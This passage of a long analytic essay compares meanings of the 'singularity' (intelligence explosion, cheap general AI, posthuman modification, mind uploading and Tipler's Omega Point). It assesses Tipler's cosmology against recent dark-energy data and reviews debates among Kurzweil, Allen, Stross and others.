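| 30 seconds | 20,000 years | 3,411 years |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds | 169,000 years | 3,414 years |
| 0 | infinite | 3,414 years |

The first column of totals follows the same sum as Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which each doubling of speed took half as long as the last. Tipler calls the quantity in this column experiential time and considers it the right measure of time near the end of the universe, since no human clock could survive then.

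The time in the fourth row is the Planck time, and physicists have no accepted theory of anything shorter. This is a serious difficulty, because the mind has had only 169,000 years of experience by then, and the infinite remainder has to fit into that shorter interval. Tipler (2007) replies in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* that the right theory has been available for decades, though very few physicists agree. In his view, Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and others found it but did not recognize it as a solution because of a philosophical problem.

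The two rates also determine whether there are event horizons. Light circles a universe of size R at a rate proportional to 1/R. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler, Graber and colleagues constructed a universe whose size near the end is proportional to T − t. Light then goes round infinitely many times, so every place can exchange signals with every other until the end, and no horizon forms. In a collapse dominated by radiation, R is proportional to √(T − t) and the number of circuits is finite. In a closed universe containing only dust, light has just enough time for one circuit between the beginning and the end.

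The horizonless model needs matter with a negative pressure equal to a third of its energy density. Tipler and colleagues show that a suitable field could have this property, but they admit that ordinary matter and radiation grow denser faster than the field and would dominate before the end. They therefore fall back on the lopsided collapse, which requires someone to steer it.

### Raising the dead

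John Leslie's review *Anyone for eternity*, in the London Review of Books, describes Tipler's imagined end as a union of infinitely many loving minds, including "the infinitely improved minds of you and me". We would join this union through simulation. Tipler believes that a person dies completely when the brain dies, and that only a deliberate act in the far future could bring anyone back.

If, as the Bekenstein bound implies, a human being can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits, then there are at most 2 to the power of that number of possible human states, which is a finite number. A civilization with unlimited computing power could therefore use a negligible fraction of it to simulate every possible person, including everyone who had ever died, without any record of who had actually lived. It could do the same with whole worlds, since Tipler estimates that a universe the size of the visible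 one has at most about 10 to the power of 10¹²³ possible states.

But nearly everyone simulated this way would be somebody who never existed. They would include people who remembered your childhood with one detail changed, and people whose lives were nothing but pain. To simulate only people who had really lived, the simulators would need records, and most of the dead left none. As with an upload, there is also the question of whether a simulated person would be the original or only somebody very like him.

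Tipler also has to explain why anyone would resurrect the dead. In 1989 he left resurrection, and the kind of life that followed, entirely to the discretion of the Omega Point, and compared the gift to what theologians call grace. He later argued from game theory that cooperative strategies beat selfish ones in the long run, so the beings near the end would be altruists, and that resurrection would take a trivial share of their resources. In other simulated contests, however, a population of cooperators attracts cheats, the cheats multiply, and the cycle starts again. The ease of resurrection doesn't make kindness more likely either, because a sadist could raise the dead just as easily.

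### Rees on black holes

At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected to the second step, telling Tipler that many physicists, himself included, did not accept Hawking's proof that complete evaporation would destroy information. Tipler replied that even they agreed there was a problem about how the information gets out, and that every other solution required new laws of physics. He said his own needed only general relativity, because without event horizons everything that falls into a black hole eventually comes out.

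That reply has become much weaker. Hawking changed his mind in 2004. Don Page had worked out in 1993 how to tell whether information escapes. As a black hole evaporates, the radiation it has given off becomes increasingly entangled with what remains inside. If information survives, this entanglement must start falling about halfway through, at what is now called the Page time, and end at zero. In Hawking's calculation it rises to the end. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington, and independently Ahmed Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield, calculated that the entanglement does fall, as Page had said it should. The calculations concern simplified black holes and do not explain how the information gets out, but they suggest that quantum theory and gravity, correctly combined, already preserve it. If so, black holes can evaporate without breaking unitarity, the universe may expand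 for ever, and Tipler's third step fails, along with everything that depends on it.

Tipler's third step resembles a recent conjecture. In *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, Ngo (2026) conjectures that the universe ends before its smallest black hole reaches the Page time, so the paradox never arises in practice. The black holes astronomers have found easily satisfy this condition, since the lightest would need about 10⁶⁷ years to reach that point. Much smaller ones may have formed just after the Big Bang, but under the conjecture a universe that lasts 35 billion years could contain none lighter than about 750 million tonnes. A confirmed observation of a small black hole's final burst would refute both the conjecture and Tipler's third step. Ngo's conjecture does not require living beings to steer anything, and Ngo expects the collapse to destroy everything in the universe.

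### Ellis and Coule on the Bekenstein bound

In 1992, the cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule raised another objection to the theory. They argued that the second version of the Bekenstein bound applies to any closed universe near its end, with R as the size of the universe. In that case, the information in the universe must fall to zero as the universe collapses, whereas an Omega Point requires that information to become infinite.

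In reply, Tipler calculated when this limit would conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. The entropy already present in the background radiation would exceed the limit once the collapsing universe had heated to about 50,000 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of particle energy. In a much larger universe, this would happen at around 1,000 GeV, well within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists have no reason to think the second law fails at such energies, so Tipler concluded that Ellis and Coule were using the wrong version of the limit and that horizons must be absent.

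His calculation does show that the second law, a collapse with horizons, and this version of the bound cannot all be true. Tipler gives up the horizons, but one can instead give up this version of the bound, as the physicist Raphael Bousso did in 1999. Bousso's replacement limits only the entropy that crosses certain converging light rays leaving a surface, not all the entropy in the volume inside it, and it does not require zero entropy near a singularity with horizons. Tipler reports that Bekenstein, who discovered the bound, accepted the change, but Tipler considers both men mistaken. Without the earlier version, from which Tipler derives the fourth step, an ordinary collapse with horizons breaks no law.

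### The accelerating expansion

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found from distant exploding stars that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a positive cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of space. If dark energy is only that, the universe would never collapse, and Tipler and Barrow had shown that life would eventually die out in such a universe.

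Tipler answers that our descendants will stop the acceleration. According to him, the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, and a positive one almost exactly cancels it. The two would cancel completely if the field were in its lowest state, but he claims that the excess of matter over antimatter in the universe holds it slightly above that, and that the small remainder is dark energy. Nuclear fusion releases only 0.7 percent of the mass of hydrogen as energy, while a process that destroyed matter outright would release all of it, about 140 times as much. Tipler expects future civilizations to destroy matter for this energy. As they use up the matter, the Higgs field will settle into its lowest state, the acceleration will stop, and the universe will begin to contract.

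This depends on a link between matter and dark energy that physicists do not generally accept. The Standard Model of particle physics does allow a process that destroys matter in this way, but at ordinary temperatures it is so rare that nobody expects it to happen even once in the visible universe. Tipler predicts that someone will find a way to use it. The matter would also have to disappear everywhere, and while the expansion accelerates, no traveller from Earth can reach galaxies that are now more than about 10 billion light years away. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, and that they will all do the same thing without ever having communicated. He infers that these species exist from the requirement that life survive, which is what the theory was supposed to prove.

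### The charge of pseudoscience

Reviewing the 1994 book in *Nature*, Ellis called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The physicist Sean Carroll treated Tipler as a crackpot in *The Varieties of Crackpot Experience* (Preposterous Universe, 2009), and remarked that such people always see themselves on the side of Galileo. The philosopher Graham Oppy mentioned in *Colonising the Galaxies* that some readers wondered whether the theory was an elaborate joke. The theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was more welcoming, and in *Breaking a Taboo* (1995) credited Tipler with breaking an intellectual taboo by treating God and immortality as subjects for a physicist. Birtel complained of Tipler's exaggerations and arrogant style, but added that nobody would have noticed the theory if he had presented it modestly.

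The book opens by calling the theory testable, as a critical notice published by Internet Infidels points out, and this is partly true. Tipler predicted that the Higgs particle would have a mass of about 220 GeV, but in 2012 physicists found it at 125 GeV. He also proposed an inexpensive experiment to test his account of the early universe. If that account is right, a very thin graphite filter should let through 39 percent more of the cosmic background radiation than standard physics predicts. Pseudoscientists seldom offer such exact ways to prove them wrong. The charge of pseudoscience has more force against Tipler's response to contrary evidence. When the universe's expansion turned out to be accelerating, he kept his prediction of a collapse by adding a new technology and a large number of unseen civilizations to the theory.

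The claim that an Omega Point is possible under special conditions is separate from the claim that it must happen. In a mailing-list post, Sandberg (1998), *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, called the first "fairly accepted", with doubts about technical matters such as colonizing the whole universe or surviving as patterns in a hot plasma. That was a fair summary before most physicists had taken account of the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The second claim has never had much support.

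David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, was the best-known physicist to take the first claim seriously. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he held that the laws of physics must allow a computer that could simulate any physically possible environment, and that a collapse of Tipler's kind would provide the unlimited steps and memory for it. He rejected the theology, arguing that the people near the end would have finite knowledge at every moment before it and could still make mistakes, so they would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and we cannot tell what they would want. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) Deutsch wrote that observation had ruled out Tipler's cosmology. His view of knowledge did not depend on the collapse, but Tipler's promise of resurrection does.

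Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, uses the term "scientific theology" for this kind of speculation about how the cosmos will end and what its purpose is. That is probably a better description than "pseudoscience", since the equations are real, though the purpose does not come from them.

### New evidence for a collapse

A collapse no longer looks as unlikely as it did when Deutsch gave up on the idea. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey telescope in Arizona, measures how galaxies are spaced at different distances, which shows how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Together with other data, its results suggest that dark energy has weakened recently. Ngo lists three possible outcomes. Dark energy may strengthen again, in which case the universe expands for ever. It may fall towards zero but stay positive, in which case the expansion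 slows for ever without reversing. Or it may become negative and make the universe collapse.

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) works out a case of the third kind. In its model, dark energy combines a negative cosmological constant with an axion, a very light particle field whose energy is now decreasing. With the values that best fit the data, the universe grows to 1.69 times its present size about 11 billion years from now, then shrinks and ends about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33.3 billion years.

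The figure is much less certain than it sounds. The authors also give a simplified formula,

lifespan = 13.8 + 14.5 × (2π − 2 arctan √λ) / (3√λ) billion years

where λ is the size of the negative constant, measured against the total energy density of the universe today.

| λ | Lifespan by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1.61 (best fit) | 31 billion years |
| 0.69 (average of the values that fit) | 42 billion years |
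| 0.1 | 100 billion years |
| 0.01 | 308 billion years |
| 0 | no end |

The full model gives 33.3 billion years for the first row and 40.3 billion for the second. Luu and colleagues accept that a value of zero also fits the data but consider it less likely. They searched positive and negative values of the constant separately and fixed one property of the axion in advance.

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) models dark energy as a field that rolls from the top of a hill into a valley. In this model, the universe eventually collapses if the valley floor lies below zero energy. The paper puts the probability of this at 93.8 percent, given the data, but does not give a date.

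The 93.8 percent figure assumes that the model is true, that the hill keeps the same shape in places the field has not yet reached, and that the ranges of values Gialamas allowed at the start were reasonable, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse. The best fit lies in the other 6.2 percent, where the valley floor is above zero and the universe never collapses. That fit also requires the field to have started extraordinarily close to the top of the hill, for reasons nobody knows, and puts the field's mass almost at the upper end of the allowed range. The model gives no date for the start of a contraction.

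The weakening of dark energy is uncertain. Much of the evidence from the first year of DESI data depended on combining the data with observations of 194 relatively nearby exploding stars. When Gialamas and colleagues left those stars out, nearly all of the advantage over a constant dark energy disappeared. The three-year data favour a change even without any exploding stars, which makes the evidence harder to dismiss.

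If the universe does collapse in this way, the conclusion of Tipler's third step will be true, although his reason for it was probably wrong, and nobody will have had to annihilate any matter. But the collapse would be the wrong kind for his theory. Both models treat space as flat, and in the simplest flat universe light never returns to where it started. In Luu and colleagues' model, the motion of the axion dominates the last stage, so the size of the universe shrinks roughly as the cube root of the time left. Light then covers only a finite distance before the end, and event horizons form. Luu and colleagues think it plausible that matter will be squeezed together until the universe ends in giant black holes, which is almost the opposite of an Omega Point.

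Steering such a collapse would be hopeless even if space were closed. In *Genesis*, Tipler uses a lower limit of about 3 trillion light years for the present radius of the universe, which makes its circumference at least 20 trillion. In Luu and colleagues' model, a signal leaving Earth today would cover about 15 billion light years, measured in today's distances, before the universe ends. That is less than a thousandth of one circuit, and Tipler's theory requires signals to complete infinitely many.

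## Which meanings imply which

An intelligence explosion and Tipler's Omega Point do not require each other. An intelligence explosion could happen in a universe that expands forever, whereas the Omega Point requires one that collapses. Some other species could steer that collapse long after humans had died out. Other pairs are harder to separate, because one event could cause the other or make it much more likely. Several writers have tried to sort out the meanings of "singularity", each for a different purpose.

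### Earlier classifications

Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complains that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it critically. So in 1998 he invited 34 people, including Tipler, to comment on Vinge's version alone, and thirteen did. In his comment, Bostrom split Vinge's idea into three claims: that technology will at some point advance extremely fast (Verticality), that people will create minds superior to their own (Superintelligence), and that nobody can foresee what comes after (Unpredictability). If the first two came true but the third did not, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another.

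A mailing-list post by Hanson quotes Vinge's answer, which calls Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. So Vinge defined the singularity by superintelligence and treated its speed as a prediction. Hanson objected that this left the most controversial part without an argument. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants, given another billion years, might create superhuman minds and a world we could hardly imagine. But Vinge expected such minds within decades and such a world a few years later.

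Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, was annoyed that people mashed three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support each other. Together they imply that technological progress speeds up further progress and will eventually produce minds better than ours. Those minds will then use their intelligence to improve themselves further, and the result will be stranger than most science fiction.

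The strong claims conflict. If technology follows smooth curves, forecasters can extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to say what computers will be like in 2099. An absolute prediction horizon would make such forecasts impossible, and an intelligence explosion would turn the curve sharply upwards long before 2099. The explosion also conflicts with the absolute horizon, because saying that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they hit physical limits is a prediction about what they will do.

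In 2010 Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term. He wanted to match mathematical models to meanings, so some of his entries describe the shape of a growth curve rather than an event.

| Sandberg's meaning | Closest of the five |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | None |
| B. Technology that speeds up its own development | None, though an intelligence explosion is a special case |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
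| D. Emergence of superintelligence | None; an intelligence explosion is one route to it |
| E. Prediction horizon | None |
| F. Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Posthuman modification, but also succession by machines |
| G. Complexity disaster, a crisis brought on by growing interconnection | None |
| H. Inflexion point, where growth begins to slow | None |
| I. Infinite progress in a finite time | Omega Point, in a footnote |

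Of the meanings compared here, only the intelligence explosion exactly matches one of Sandberg's lettered definitions. Cheap general AI has no definition of its own, and Sandberg seems unsure where to put it. He files Hanson's model of machine workers under A but also describes it as an economic version of a "linear singularity", which he files under D and F. None of these definitions suits a model in which machines need only match humans and computer prices fall at a fixed rate. Uploading has no definition of its own either, because Sandberg treats it as one way of making workers that an employer can copy.

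Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and mentions Tipler as a possible exception in a footnote to entry I. Tipler is only a partial exception, because the minds inside the collapse experience endless time and, as Sandberg points out, there is literally no "after". Tipler describes the end of history, whereas Sandberg's other entries describe changes within it, most of them followed by a new state of affairs. Tipler's theory is therefore of little use to someone comparing models of economic and technological growth.

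Two years later Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, tried to turn the subject into conjectures that evidence could refute. They sent possible contributors fifteen questions, beginning with what the hypothesis claims and how anyone could test it. They recognised two scenarios, a superintelligence made of software and a race of enhanced posthumans, and they put uploads with the posthumans. They counted a text as being about a technological singularity only if it involved both acceleration and discontinuity. They treated singularities of space and time as a separate subject, which leaves out the Omega Point.

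Thorstad later adopted this test, requiring that a quantity's growth accelerate and so cause a discontinuity in human history. Even ordinary exponential growth accelerates, so that requirement excludes very little. Whether something counts as a singularity therefore depends mostly on the discontinuity, which Eden and colleagues allow to last anywhere from a few hours to years.

They also set out the usual argument from acceleration. Technological progress has long been speeding up, it will probably do so for several more decades, and if it does, it will transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies. A reader could accept every step of this argument and still not know whether to expect cheap AI, uploads or posthuman children.

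### The five meanings side by side

| | Intelligence explosion | Cheap general AI | Posthuman modification | Mind uploading | Omega Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The intelligence of machines | The price of mental work | Human bodies and brains | What a human mind runs on | The whole universe |
| By what mechanism | AI improves AI, and each gain speeds up the next | AI does any human mental task for less than a human | Drugs, genes or implants | Engineers scan a brain and run a model of it | Life steers a collapse and thinks ever faster |
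| Over what time | Months to decades | Years | Decades to centuries | Decades to develop, then perhaps years to spread | Billions of years by clocks, endless as experienced |
| Needs superintelligence? | Yes, as its result | No | No | No | Not by definition, but hard to imagine without it |
| Needs accelerating progress? | Yes, in AI itself | No | No | No | Only in the speed of thought near the end |
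| Does anything become infinite? | Only in some models | No | No | No | Yes, the information processed |
| Do humans take part? | At the start | As owners and customers | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody resurrects them |
| What would show that it had happened? | Ever shorter doublings of AI ability, beyond what more computers and staff explain, ending in superintelligence | No mental job left in which a person is the cheaper choice | A modified person far beyond any unmodified one | An upload that remembers what its original learned | Nothing, before the end |

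Tipler differs from everyone else in the row on infinity, since people who use explosion equations don't expect them to hold to infinity. Kurzweil has speculated that a future civilization could exceed any finite level of intelligence by creating new universes and colonising them, but his date of 2045 for the singularity doesn't depend on this.

People alive at the time could carry out four of the tests in the last row, but not the fifth, which is for the Omega Point. At every moment before the end of a collapsing universe, its inhabitants will have processed only a finite amount of information, so they could never confirm that the total would be infinite. Astronomers could still refute Tipler's theory by showing that the universe will expand for ever.

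### Cases that separate them

A singularity in the sense of cheap AI does not imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI does all paid mental work, including AI research, for less than people charge, but that research gets harder exactly as fast as the AI researchers speed it up. Then a equals b in the earlier equation for software progress, and every doubling takes as long as the last.

Ten steady doublings would still multiply software quality by 1,024, so superintelligence might well arrive without any explosion. The legal philosopher John Danaher allows for this in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), where his scale runs from no human-level AI, through human-level and superhuman AI, to an intelligence explosion. He thinks superhuman AI without an explosion might have much the same practical consequences as with one, though perhaps less severe.

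An intelligence explosion doesn't imply posthuman modification, uploading or cheap AI. A system could improve itself faster and faster until it was superintelligent, while its owners kept it in one guarded building and used it only to design weapons. Nobody would have altered a human being or copied a brain, and employers couldn't use the system. Sandberg would call this singularity local, because only one entity or a small group gains the new ability, whereas a global one spreads through the economy. Some writers would still count only an intelligence explosion as a singularity. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, quotes Michael Anissimov, who wanted to reserve the word for a greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress and to exclude life extension and biotechnology.

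Uploading can also happen without the other developments. Ten uploads that each run at a tenth of normal speed do as much work as one person, so wages and research go on as before. Eden and colleagues group uploads with posthumans, which makes much more sense for fast uploads than for slow ones. An upload with good backups could outlive any human, so it might count as posthuman under Bostrom's definition, which includes exceptional length of healthy life. But at a tenth of normal speed, it would need 5,000 calendar years to experience 500.

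If parents enhance their children for ten generations, the result counts as posthuman modification, and it might also be superintelligence without a machine. In a 1997 definition that Danaylov quotes, Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence is a computer or cultured brain tissue. But if every generation gains about the same amount and takes about 25 years, there is no intelligence explosion. By Eden and colleagues' test, this would not be a technological singularity either, because nothing accelerates and there is no sudden break, although one part of their book is about posthumans.

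The last case is a universe that recollapses with no life in it. None of the five events happens, even though this is the only one of these cases that must end in a singularity in the physicists' sense. Tipler denies that such a collapse is possible, but his argument for that is one of the weakest parts of his theory. Endless thought might not need a collapse. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life in an ever-expanding universe could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy, by thinking more and more slowly and sleeping longer and longer in between. The expansion now appears to be accelerating, though, and if that continues, Dyson's strategy probably fails.

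### Links that need an extra premise

One event can still lead to another without implying it, and how likely that is depends on what else has to be true. John Smart, a futurist whom Danaylov also quotes, expects technology to become autonomous in its development, superior to humans in its mental complexity, or effectively instantaneous in its self-improvement. If only one of these happens at first, he expects the others soon after. Sandberg wrote more cautiously that the elements people conflate are likely to occur in parallel but need not.

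Cheap general AI could lead to an intelligence explosion because AI research is mental work. Once AI does this work for less than a researcher's salary, a company can run as many AI researchers as it has computers for. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. This would be an explosion only if the following decade brought even more progress.

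The extra premise is that returns to research stay high enough to keep a above b, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold back progress. Yudkowsky described the same premise as a chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the total, including the first improvement, levels off at ten. If it is 1.1, the 25th round alone brings nearly eleven improvements, and later rounds bring more.

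An intelligence explosion could also lead to cheap AI, and this is probably easier than the reverse. A superintelligence could presumably design smaller, cheaper systems for ordinary office work, and its owners would have a financial reason to sell them.

Uploads would lead to cheap labour if computing were cheap enough. Sandberg found that growth models strongly support the general claim that growth becomes extremely fast once anyone can copy skilled minds at low cost. The contract lawyer earns $100 an hour and each of her copies wants $5 an hour, so a copy is profitable only if the computer that runs it at normal speed rents for less than $95 an hour. If the rent is $1,000, running the copy at a tenth of normal speed doesn't help, because it cuts the rent to $100 but also cuts her earnings to $10. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the rent at normal speed falls below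 $95 in a little under seven years.

So ten slow uploads could be an early sign of a collapse in wages, even though they would not themselves affect wages. The collapse would happen only if someone agreed to be copied, the law permitted it, and AI could not do the work for less. On present trends, the last condition will not be met.

An intelligence explosion could make uploading possible by ending the shortage of skilled labour. A map of a human brain would need 150 million years of checking, which three hundred million AI workers could do in six months. Learning to infer a neuron's behaviour from a scan could take longer, because it requires experiments on living tissue.

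Superintelligence can't make uploading possible if brains lack scale separation, and even if they have it, someone still has to want uploads. In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. It would have no reason to upload anyone and might leave no one alive. He also thought uploading could come first. If fast hardware arrived while AI software remained very hard to write, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people, run at higher speed.

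Tipler's resurrection and uploading both assume that a program can be conscious and can be a particular person. But an upload comes from a scan, so Dave's own memories cause DigiDave's. Tipler's simulators would run every possible person, and one of them would have Dave's memories merely because such a person is possible. On Parfit's view, which requires the right kind of cause, DigiDave might give Dave everything he should care about while Tipler's copy gives him nothing. To get from uploading to resurrection, one must also assume that exact likeness is enough, whatever produced it.

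This makes a person less likely to survive through resurrection than through uploading. The woman who put her chance of surviving a perfect scan at 40 percent might think that, if she would survive a scan, there is a 25 percent chance that likeness alone would be enough. Her chance of surviving in a perfect simulation of Tipler's kind is then 10 percent, without accounting for the chance that the universe won't collapse or that nobody in it will want to resurrect her. If no program can be conscious, resurrection fails. The universe could still reach an Omega Point, with infinite information processing, but nobody would experience it.

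Uncertainty grows quickly over a sequence of steps. Someone who is certain of cheap AI, and gives a 60 percent chance to each of the next three steps (an intelligence explosion, then uploading, then resurrection), should give the whole sequence only about 22 percent.

### The five meanings in December 2026

By the tests in the table, none of the five events has happened. AI meets the price condition for cheap general AI on many tasks, but the Remote Labor Index shows that it isn't capable enough to meet the ability condition.

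METR found only one speed-up at Anthropic, and it would take a series of ever shorter doublings to show an intelligence explosion. That finding still suggests that AI can speed up its own development while it is unreliable at ordinary freelance work. If that continues, the explosion could come before cheap general AI, the reverse of the order most people would expect.

Eden and colleagues asked whether it makes sense to speak of a singularity in a single field, such as chess or driving. Mathematics is now the best candidate, because AI solved a major open problem there about 28 years earlier than the median AI researcher had expected. The advance was abrupt, but a breakthrough in one field does not satisfy any of the five definitions.

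Nobody has yet modified a person to think far better than any unmodified human, and no simulated fly has remembered what the original fly learned. Rapid progress in AI could bring mind uploading much sooner, but it would speed up embryo selection less, because the children would still have to grow up. It has almost no bearing on whether the Omega Point could happen, which depends far more on dark energy.

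## How mixing the meanings obstructs debate

Someone who uses one word for several events can easily argue like this:

1. Computers have grown exponentially more powerful for a century, and AI already does a good deal of office work.
2. So the singularity is coming.
3. In the singularity, people will copy their minds into computers and live as long as they like.
4. So I will be able to copy my mind into a computer.

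"Singularity" means accelerating change or cheap AI in line 2 but mind uploading in line 3, so the argument fails even though each line seems to follow from the one before. The evidence in line 1 has almost no bearing on whether anyone can scan a brain. Logicians call this fallacy equivocation. Sceptics can commit it too, by showing that brain scanning is hopeless, concluding that the singularity is a fantasy, and then dismissing the idea of machines that design better machines.

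Few people argue so bluntly, because usually one person uses the word and another draws the conclusion. In *Welcome to the Singularity*, a post on the forum Free Republic, srmanuel (2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity" on 22 November 2026 about a claim that Tesla's new driving software was 25 times safer. Musk used the same greeting when he told another user that superintelligence had arrived. The poster quoted both remarks and asked whether AI had now surpassed human intelligence and was rapidly improving itself, though safer cars are not evidence of either.

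### "Nothing grows to infinity"

A common objection is that nothing in nature reaches infinity, so there can be no singularity. This refutes a literal finite-time singularity but does not affect most of the other meanings, because only Tipler's Omega Point among them requires an infinity. Sandberg blamed the word "singularity" for leading people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

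A more careful version is that every exponential curve must level off. Sandberg explains why growth in resource use must. Even a civilization that spread through space at the speed of light could reach only a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out. That volume grows by about 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent a year after a thousand years, so any steady exponential growth in the use of materials would eventually outrun it. But this ceiling is extremely high, and to rule out an intelligence explosion, a critic has to show that there is a low one. If AI software doubled in quality fifteen more times and then never improved again, its progress would follow an S-curve, but the software would still be more than 30,000 times better than today's.

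Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a better objection in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so people at any point on it see slow growth behind them and a steep climb ahead. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole and not to a point of infinity. Densities at the horizon, he wrote, are merely large enough to make it difficult to see past. (The physics is wrong, since space at a horizon can be almost empty. Gravity is what keeps the light in.)

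His answer deals with infinity, which was the easier problem. If the curve looks the same from every point on it, its shape gives no reason to put the horizon in 2045 rather than 1945. Kurzweil's own curve is steeper than an exponential, but it has no special point in 2045 either.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast in *Technology Review*. Allen, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, describes the singularity as a tipping point where ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities, after which nobody can predict how human life will unfold. This description combines accelerating change, superintelligence and a prediction horizon. The argument itself is about something narrower, whether people will build human-level AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't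 Near* sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must either understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers have only scraped the surface.

Allen and Greaves expected brain science to slow down instead, because each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining. They called this the complexity brake.

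Kurzweil (2011) began *Kurzweil Responds* by complaining that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay on accelerating returns. He then defended the trends by arguing that software improves as well as hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only hardware improves, but the planning problem had an exact mathematical statement, and nobody could state the problem of how the brain works that way.

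Kurzweil came closest to addressing Allen's point when he argued that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design can't be endlessly complicated. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what those instructions produce.

Meanwhile Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, had published a different defence, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. This supports uploading, the option of duplicating brains. Anyone following the debate that month could have read doubts about neuroscience, a defence of exponential trends and a case for copying brains, all presented as arguments about whether the singularity was near.

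Since then, engineers have made most of their progress through the remaining option, building something from scratch. Cheap computing made this possible, which counts in Kurzweil's favour. Allen and Greaves may still be right about the brain. Their argument now looks weak against human-level AI by 2045 but fairly strong against early uploading and against Kurzweil's prediction that brains will merge with machines. Anyone who simply says that Kurzweil won the singularity debate also credits him with being right about the merger.

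Treating the singularity as a package causes a similar problem with probabilities. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that within a century people might have built molecular robots and superintelligent AI, uploaded their brains and achieved eternal life, but he thought these possibilities less likely than many of his readers did. Someone who expects superintelligence but doubts uploading could truthfully call the whole package unlikely, and an audience that heard only that would be badly misinformed about AI.

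### The rapture of the nerds

"Rapture of the nerds" is a joke comparing the singularity to the rapture, an event in which some Protestants believe Christ will lift the faithful to heaven before the end of the world. The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Hanson's *Stross on Singularity*, was tired of emails from readers who assumed he believed in the singularity because he had written about it. In 2011 he corrected them in an essay called "Three arguments against the singularity".

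Stross addressed his three targets separately. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) lists them as human-level AI, mind uploading, and the idea that we might live in a simulation. Against human-level AI, he argued that people want machines that serve them. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* includes extracts in which he describes an AI that perceives our needs as its own and has no sense of self. He thought such a machine would be no more likely to raise its own intelligence and acquire new motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that there would be only "increasingly solicitous machines", with no take-off, hard or slow.

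He described today's AI assistants rather well, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better one, whether or not it wants to. A hand won't build a motorcycle by itself, but people use their hands to build them. AI companies likewise already use their models to help make the next ones.

Stross objected to uploading on different grounds. He did not think it obviously impossible, but he expected it to cause theological arguments at least as fierce as those over abortion. A reader can therefore reject his argument about AI and still accept the one about uploading.

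The comparison with religion also fits some meanings much better than others. It fits Tipler's almost perfectly, since he promises God, resurrection and eternal life. It fits some hopes of uploading, in which the mind leaves the body and escapes death. Stross called a follow-up essay "Federov's Rapture", after Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise all the dead.

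There is even a little evidence that hope has affected predictions about uploading. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared the dates people had publicly predicted for uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to Kelly, the dates matched. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the same pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find it.

Believers get much less from Good's argument. Good promised nobody eternal life, and he thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile. Vinge thought humans might go extinct. One could still compare an intelligence explosion to a prophecy of doom, but the argument's premises are about research and computers, and METR could look for evidence of one of those premises in a company's records.

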